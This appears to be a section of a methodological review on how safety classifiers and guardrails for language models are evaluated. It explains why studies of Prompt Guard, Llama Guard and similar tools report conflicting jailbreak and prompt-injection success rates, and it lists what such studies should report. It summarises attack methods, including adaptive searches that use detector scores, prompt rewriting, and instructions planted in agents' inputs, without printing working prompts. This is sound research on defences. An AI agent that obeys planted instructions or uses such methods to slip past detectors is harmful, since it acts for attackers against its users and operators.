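Checking answers with the same classifier that checks prompts can add very little protection. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used a model called Jev to block the most suspicious prompts and to review the answers to moderately suspicious ones. The review reduced the share of harmful prompts that the main model answered from 6.5% to 5.6%, but it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 4.0%. These changes come from only 13 blocked answers, and one of the researchers who read them judged 6 harmless.

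The order of the checks can matter more than their number. In an earlier version of their defence, Bayoumi and colleagues screened each prompt with a classifier and applied the other protection only to prompts it flagged as risky, so that ordinary users wouldn't be affected. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers later removed it. Adding a classifier usually gives a system another chance to catch a harmful request, but with this one, any request it missed skipped the rest of the defence.

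## Why do studies of the same classifier report different rates?

Xin and colleagues found that Meta's Prompt Guard let almost no jailbreaks through. Nasr and colleagues attacked a detector of the same name and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both figures can be right, because the two studies measured different things. The studies differ in many ways, and it is hard to tell which differences matter.

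### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. The two rates can't be meaningfully compared if doctors followed the first group for two years and the second for three. Attack success rates are likewise estimates of underlying quantities, and researchers often compare them without checking that they estimate the same quantity.

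They propose two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate comparable quantities. To judge this, a reader needs to know what each study counts as a success, what harmful goals its prompts represent, and what resources and information the attacker has. A precise definition isn't enough. If a researcher defined a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus", everyone could apply the definition perfectly without learning anything about safety.

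The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each test accurately measures what it is meant to measure. The prompts have to be harmful by the study's own definition, and the grader's mistakes must not favour one side of the comparison.

The study that compared one answer per request with the best of 392 fails the first condition. The researchers could have made the comparison fairer by taking the best of 392 from the sequence of 500 candidate texts that the established attack had generated for each request. The term "attack success rate" makes this mistake easy to miss because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while most studies report the share of goals that the attacker achieves, however many attacks that takes.

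The second condition often fails because of the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two graders, one rule-based and one based on GPT-4, frequently misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful. The graders rarely made this error with other models, so Claude 2.1 looked less safe by comparison. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt can cause a similar distortion, because the model may produce a confused answer that the grader marks as harmful. Using the same grader throughout a study doesn't prevent either problem.

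Even within one paper, rates for the same classifier may not be comparable because they count success differently. In the automated search by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on agents guarded by Prompt Guard 2 succeeded in 75% to 99% of scenarios, depending on the agent. In their public competition, 1% to 24% of submissions succeeded against the same classifier. The search counted a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries worked, while the competition figures divide successful submissions by all submissions, including those from beginners.

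In the competition, submissions also succeeded more often with Prompt Guard 2 than without it on five of the six model configurations (24% compared with 9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash). A detector that only blocks text is unlikely to help an attacker. The difference probably arose because the two challenges attracted different people, or because participants used in one what they had learned in the other.

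### Two studies of Prompt Guard

The studies by Xin and Nasr differ in at least five ways that could affect the result. First, Xin and colleagues tested the original Prompt Guard, while Nasr and colleagues tested the second version. The two are easy to confuse because both have 86 million parameters, but they were trained for different tasks. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* describes the newer models as detectors of explicit, known attack patterns. Neither study tested both versions, so their results don't show how much the change matters.

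The version isn't the whole explanation, because two studies of the first Prompt Guard also got different results. Wang and colleagues found that it missed 94% of prompts from TAP, one of the rewriting attacks, and 94% of prompts from DrAttack, which splits a request into parts. Xin and colleagues found that it missed at most 6% of TAP prompts and almost no DrAttack prompts.

The threshold and the choice of labels may account for that contradiction. The first Prompt Guard gives every text three probabilities, for "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak", which add up to one. Xin and colleagues added the last two and flagged a text if the sum reached 0.99, which means the classifier gave it at most a 1% probability of being benign. This version was notorious for treating ordinary messages as injections, and the rule flagged all the harmless prompts in the study.

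Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* recommends using both labels for material from third parties, such as web pages, and only the "jailbreak" label for a user's own messages. Xin and colleagues were testing users' messages, so their setting was far stricter than Meta intended. Wang and colleagues don't state which labels or threshold they used. Their classifier caught all 1,000 of their jailbreaks shared online, many of which openly tell the model to drop its rules, but missed nearly all the TAP prompts, which tend to read like ordinary requests. Counting only the "jailbreak" label would explain this difference, but their paper doesn't confirm that they did so. Nasr and colleagues don't give a threshold either.

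The attackers' tasks also differed. Xin and colleagues counted every jailbreak that got past the classifier, even if the model then refused the request. Nasr and colleagues tested prompt injections and counted only those that the agent obeyed. Their stricter count would lower the rate, so it can't explain why their rate was higher. The difference in task might explain it, because planted instructions are easier to disguise as routine messages.

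False alarms suggest a more basic difference between the studies. Nasr and colleagues give no false-alarm rate to compare with the other study's 100%, but they do report utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Averaged over their four agents, utility was 69.1% without a detector and 68.8% with Prompt Guard 2. They write that all the detectors substantially harmed utility. Protect AI's did, cutting the average to 36.1%, but their figures don't show this for Prompt Guard 2. Utility is an imperfect substitute for a false-alarm rate, since an agent may finish a task even after a detector has wrongly removed some text, but a detector that flagged everything would have made most of the tasks impossible.

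The last difference is the feedback the attacker received. Xin and colleagues ran a static test, while the search by Nasr and colleagues used the detector's scores and verdicts. This feedback seems the likely reason the search succeeded, though Nasr and colleagues also ran a standard, publicly available attack with no feedback, and they ran both attacks on agents with no detector.

The standard attack succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time without a detector and 26% of the time with Prompt Guard 2. On Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 35% of the time with or without the detector. Prompt Guard 2 was therefore stopping very little even when nobody was trying to evade it. The search raised the success rate on Gemini to 94% with the detector and 100% without it. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with or without the detector.

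Most of the headline figure therefore reflects how readily the agents obeyed planted instructions. The detector lowered the search's success rate by between 0 and 6 points. It also made successful searches somewhat longer on three of the four agents. On Gemini, for example, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to 21. (On GPT-5 Mini, it fell from 58 to 45.)

We can explain the two results better than we can rate the classifier. Xin and colleagues got near-zero pass rates because the version they tested, at the setting they used, flagged everything. Nasr and colleagues got rates above 90% because the agents were easy to attack and Prompt Guard 2 rarely intervened. Neither paper measures how many jailbreaks either version catches at a false-alarm rate an operator could accept. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%,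 but that figure comes from Meta's own test, and the results on Gemini and Llama suggest it doesn't hold for planted instructions. We also can't tell how the search would have done if it had seen only the detector's verdicts, or how Prompt Guard 2 would have done with a lower threshold.

### How protocols vary

Wang and colleagues tested 13 defences against nine kinds of attack under a single set of rules. This should make their results easier to compare than most, although the attacks follow three protocols. Some use fixed prompts that are the same for every defence. Others tailor their prompts to the guarded model, so all defences of that model face the same prompts. The rest, including TAP and the multi-turn attack X-Teaming, generate new prompts on each run, so every defence faces a different set.

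One of the defences, a filter for improbable text, shows how much uncertainty this last protocol adds. The filter blocked none of the TAP or X-Teaming prompts, so it can't have affected the outcome. Yet TAP succeeded 14% of the time with the filter and 13% without it, and X-Teaming succeeded 96% of the time with it and 91% without it. Each rate is based on 100 requests. Differences of this size between two real guards would therefore be little evidence that one is better than the other.

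The pass rate also means different things in different rows. For guards that check prompts, Wang and colleagues count every prompt that gets through. For the versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that check answers, they apparently count only harmful answers that get through, because the pass rate equals the attack success rate in every test. Llama Guard's average pass rate was 70% when it checked prompts and 23% when it checked answers, which makes it look three times as strict when checking answers. But its average attack success rate was almost the same in both cases (22.7% and 22.5%).

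The average also depends on whether a study gives equal weight to each attack or to each prompt. Wang and colleagues give each attack equal weight, although some have 1,000 prompts and others 100. By that method, an average of 60% of attack prompts got past Prompt Guard. If each prompt counted equally, the figure would be 50%. Both methods are valid, but a reader comparing averages from two studies needs to know which one each study used.

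False-alarm rates vary just as much with the protocol. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on systems that act in a physical environment, such as household robots. Llama Guard flagged 2.68% of harmless tasks when it ran at the perception stage and 18.39% when it ran at the planning stage. It read different text at each stage, and the plans probably raised more false alarms because they spell out physical actions, using verbs that can sound dangerous out of context.

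The table sets the main studies side by side. The false-alarm column keeps each study's own measure.

| Study | Classifier | Guarded model | Measure | What the attacker knew | Query budget | Sample | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, main test | Prompt Guard, first version | Seven chatbots | Pass rate | Nothing about the classifier | One final prompt per request | 417 requests per attack | 100% | At most 4% in 56 of 61 tests |
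| Wang and colleagues | Prompt Guard, first version | Llama-3-8B | Share of prompts passed | Varies by attack | Varies by attack | 100 to 1,000 prompts per attack | Mostly in charts | 0% to 100% |
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Prompt Guard 2 | Four agents | Scenarios broken at least once | Scores and verdicts | 800 per scenario | 80 scenarios | Not reported | 75% to 99% |
| Nasr and colleagues, competition | Prompt Guard 2 | Six configurations | Successful submissions | Not told of any defence | Not reported | One scenario | Not reported | 1% to 24% |
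| Xin and colleagues, adaptive test | OpenAI moderation filter | Mistral-7B | Attack success rate | Verdicts | 3.4 rounds on average | Not reported | 5% | 88% |
| Bassani and Sanchez | Llama Guard 3 8B | None | Miss rate | Nothing about the classifier | 84 templates | 100 requests | 8% | 10% on average, 100% for the best of 84 |
| Young | Qwen3Guard-8B | None | Miss rate, derived from accuracy | Nothing about the classifier | One | 935 harmful prompts | About 9%, derived | About 10% on public prompts, 64% to 71% on new ones |
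| Sharma and colleagues, automated test | Improved Constitutional Classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate | Nothing about the finished classifiers | One | 5,681 prompts | 0.38 points more refusals | 4.4% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, bounty | Production system | A Claude model | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Sample questions and rubrics | 198,000 in total | Eight target questions | 0.05% of queries | 0.005 |

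No two rows measure the same quantity under the same conditions, so the last column should not be used to rank the classifiers. The most useful comparisons are within a study, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same. For instance, researchers tested both versions of the attack on OpenAI's filter with the same model, filter and grader, so comparing those versions shows the effect of adapting the attack better than comparing any two rows does.

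### Who chooses the test?

Researchers who publish an attack or a defence want it to work, and they design their own tests. This probably affects the rates they report, but the evidence for it is uneven.

Nasr and colleagues say that they chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence. They left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before reading any outside material, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The success rates of 90% or more for three detectors in the main text come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the rates for the same detectors were 81%, 75% and 56%. These choices suit a test of whether a defence can be broken at all, but they make the headline rate closer to a maximum than to an average.

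Comparing one answer with 392 is harder to defend, because it made a new attack look better than an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues drew their examples from well-cited studies, so such problems aren't confined to obscure work. But they chose the examples to illustrate an argument and did not estimate how common the problems are. Researchers probably also publish fewer failed attacks than successful ones, which would raise the published rates, but none of the studies here measured this.

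There is better evidence that defence papers rely on old attacks. For most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often against fixed collections of known prompts or general-purpose attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Attacks on a model that Meta's researchers had trained to resist prompt injections had a reported success rate of 2% on the AgentDojo benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues' search raised it to 96%. The twelve defences cover a wide range of methods, though they aren't a random sample.

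A static test can make a useless defence look effective. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini even with no detector in place, so someone could add a detector that does nothing and still report an attack success rate of 0%. The search succeeded against the same unprotected model 75% of the time.

Defenders may use weak attacks for practical reasons, rather than because the attacks are weak. According to Nasr and colleagues, automated attacks are slow, resource-intensive and hard to tune. A fixed set of prompts takes fewer resources and lets researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Some defenders do attack their own work seriously, as Kanwat and Lee and colleagues did.

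Companies can also choose to disclose little. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, so Nasr and colleagues could describe how the other three detectors were built but not that one. Anthropic has reported a favourable judgement of its safeguards by US government testers without giving a success rate. Secrecy can be justified, since a full account of a successful attack would help the next attacker. But it can also protect a company from embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

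Even when researchers name the hosted classifier they tested, readers may not be able to tell which version it was. Xin and colleagues used OpenAI's filter under the name "omni-moderation-latest", which points to whichever version is current, so a later researcher who follows their method exactly may test a different classifier. The same study also makes it unclear which model it used for another filter, because it calls the filter o3, heads its instructions "O1" and cites the documentation for o3-mini. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

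### What a study needs to report

Leaving out the counts behind a rate can matter as much as leaving out a definition. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined a set of AI-agent guardrails that work by comparing texts. One had a published false-alarm rate of 50%, but a direct count found 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless texts, or 1.5%. The original software had estimated the rate by interpolating between two other thresholds instead of counting false alarms at the threshold in use. Recounting changed the false-alarm rate for 19 of 21 classifiers. Any reader could have caught the 50% error if the counts had appeared next to the percentage.

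Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, check that their prompts fit the definition, and report the grader's accuracy separately for each model and attack. The cases in this section suggest a longer list for studies of safety classifiers. Another researcher can reuse a rate if the study states:

- the exact version of the classifier and of the guarded model, with the dates of the test if either is a hosted service;
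- which of the classifier's labels count as a flag, the threshold, and how the researchers chose it;
- the false-alarm rate at that threshold, and what kind of harmless text they measured it on;
- what the classifier read, such as the prompt, the answer, a retrieved document or an agent's plan;
- what counts as a success, and whether the rate is a share of texts, requests, scenarios or submissions;
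- what the attacker knew about the classifier and saw after each attempt;
- how many attempts the attacker had for each goal, and when an attack stopped;
- how often the same attack succeeds with the classifier switched off;
- where the harmful requests came from, when they became public, and who checked that they were harmful;
- how often the grader errs in each direction, for each guarded model and each attack;
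- the counts behind every percentage.

A company could report all of this without publishing a working jailbreak.
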